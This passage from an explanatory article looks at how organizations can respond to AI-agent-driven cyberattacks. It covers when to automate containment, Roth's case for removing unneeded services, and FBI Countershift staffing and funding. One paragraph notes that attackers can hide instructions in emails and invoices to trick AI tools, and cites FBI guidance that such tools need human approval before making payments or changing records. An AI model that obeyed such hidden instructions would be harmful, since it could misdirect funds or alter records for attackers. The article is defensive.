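The interruptions can be damaging even when people make the decision, as the shutdowns of the farm payment tools and NEXCOL showed. A water utility could face a worse choice. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, said in Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, that the person who receives an alert at 2 a.m. may have to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply.

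The best way to choose which responses to automate is probably by how much harm a mistake would do and how easily staff could undo it. Software can suspend one account or disconnect one laptop without approval. A named person should decide whether to cut off water, hospital care or benefit payments, preferably with a tested backup for the service in place.

Many organizations use AI tools to read emails, invoices and customer requests, and an attacker can trick these tools by hiding instructions in the text. The FBI says the tools must not make payments, change records or alter system settings without a person's approval. It still supports automatic containment, where mistakes are easier to undo. Staff can restore a wrongly suspended account in minutes, while money sent to a thief may be gone for good.

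### Roth's case for smaller systems

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wants defenders to depend less on responding to attacks in time. His approach, which he calls "defensive minimalism", is to reduce what attackers can reach to the capabilities people need for their jobs (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*).

Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets and left everyone else to automated scans. AI agents make it easy to examine the other targets closely too, so obscurity no longer protects a system. Agents can examine the neglected systems that the FBI warned about, as well as the history of a company's published code and archived copies of its website.

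He doesn't think better detection will solve the problem, because an alert may arrive in seconds but the decision to take a system offline can still take an hour. In the three-hour example, the defenders run out of time at exactly one hour. If a service has already been removed, attackers can't exploit it, however long managers take to decide.

Some rough arithmetic helps show why his argument has become stronger. If a service brings an organization a yearly benefit $B$, a break-in through it would cost $L$, and the chance of one in a given year is $p$, removing it makes sense when

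$$pL > B.$$

Suppose a supplier portal saves $10,000 of staff time a year and a break-in would cost $2 million. The organization should remove the portal if the yearly chance of a break-in through it is above 0.5%. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $2,000 and the portal is worth keeping. If cheap AI agents raise the chance to 1%, the expected loss is $20,000 and the portal should go, even though its code hasn't changed. Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, and this calculation overstates the gain from removal if the attacker would have found another way in.

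Removing old tools and services can cause problems that the owner may not notice. A tool that looks unused in a 90-day record may be needed for the annual accounts. The few people who still use an old telephone or web service may be unable to use the new one, and a government agency can't drop them as a company might drop unprofitable customers. Staff who lose a convenient tool may also start sending files through personal accounts, creating a new risk that the security team can't see.

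Defenders can limit these problems by switching a service off temporarily before deleting it and seeing who complains. They should wait a full year before deleting anything connected with taxes, enrollment or accounts. Roth's approach is most convincing for forgotten systems and duplicate services, where cleanup has few drawbacks. It is harder to apply to a public service like NEXCOL, which exporters need to reach from outside.

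### Who can follow the advice

Caputo (2026) reports in *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* that officials described Countershift as a "whole-of-government effort". All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, and anyone from a large bank to a county government can join. Leatherman also wants victims to report attacks quickly so that the bureau can warn others. This could be especially valuable against attackers who use the same tools on hundreds of targets, provided the warnings reach other targets before the AI agents do.

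John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said such campaigns usually achieve very little because they reach people who already agree with them. He thought the FBI's involvement gave this one a better chance and called the recommendations solid, but said towns and cities needed money to carry them out (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative*).

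Strand told Zurier that organizations should hire now. Roy Katmor, chief executive of Orchid Security, replied in effect that they can't match autonomous attacks by hiring alone, and he wants the government to fund automated defenses. Katmor's company sells security products, but the staffing figures support his point about hiring for small organizations. Keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and sick days, and a rural hospital or water utility may have only a handful of IT staff in total.

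Thomas wants federal money for monitoring that several small operators can share, and so does Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens. If 20 utilities shared a team of five, each would pay for a quarter of a position. The team could spot an attack at 2 a.m., but it wouldn't necessarily know which machines a town can disconnect while keeping its water running. Each utility would still need someone who knows this, can be reached at any hour, and has the authority to decide what to disconnect.
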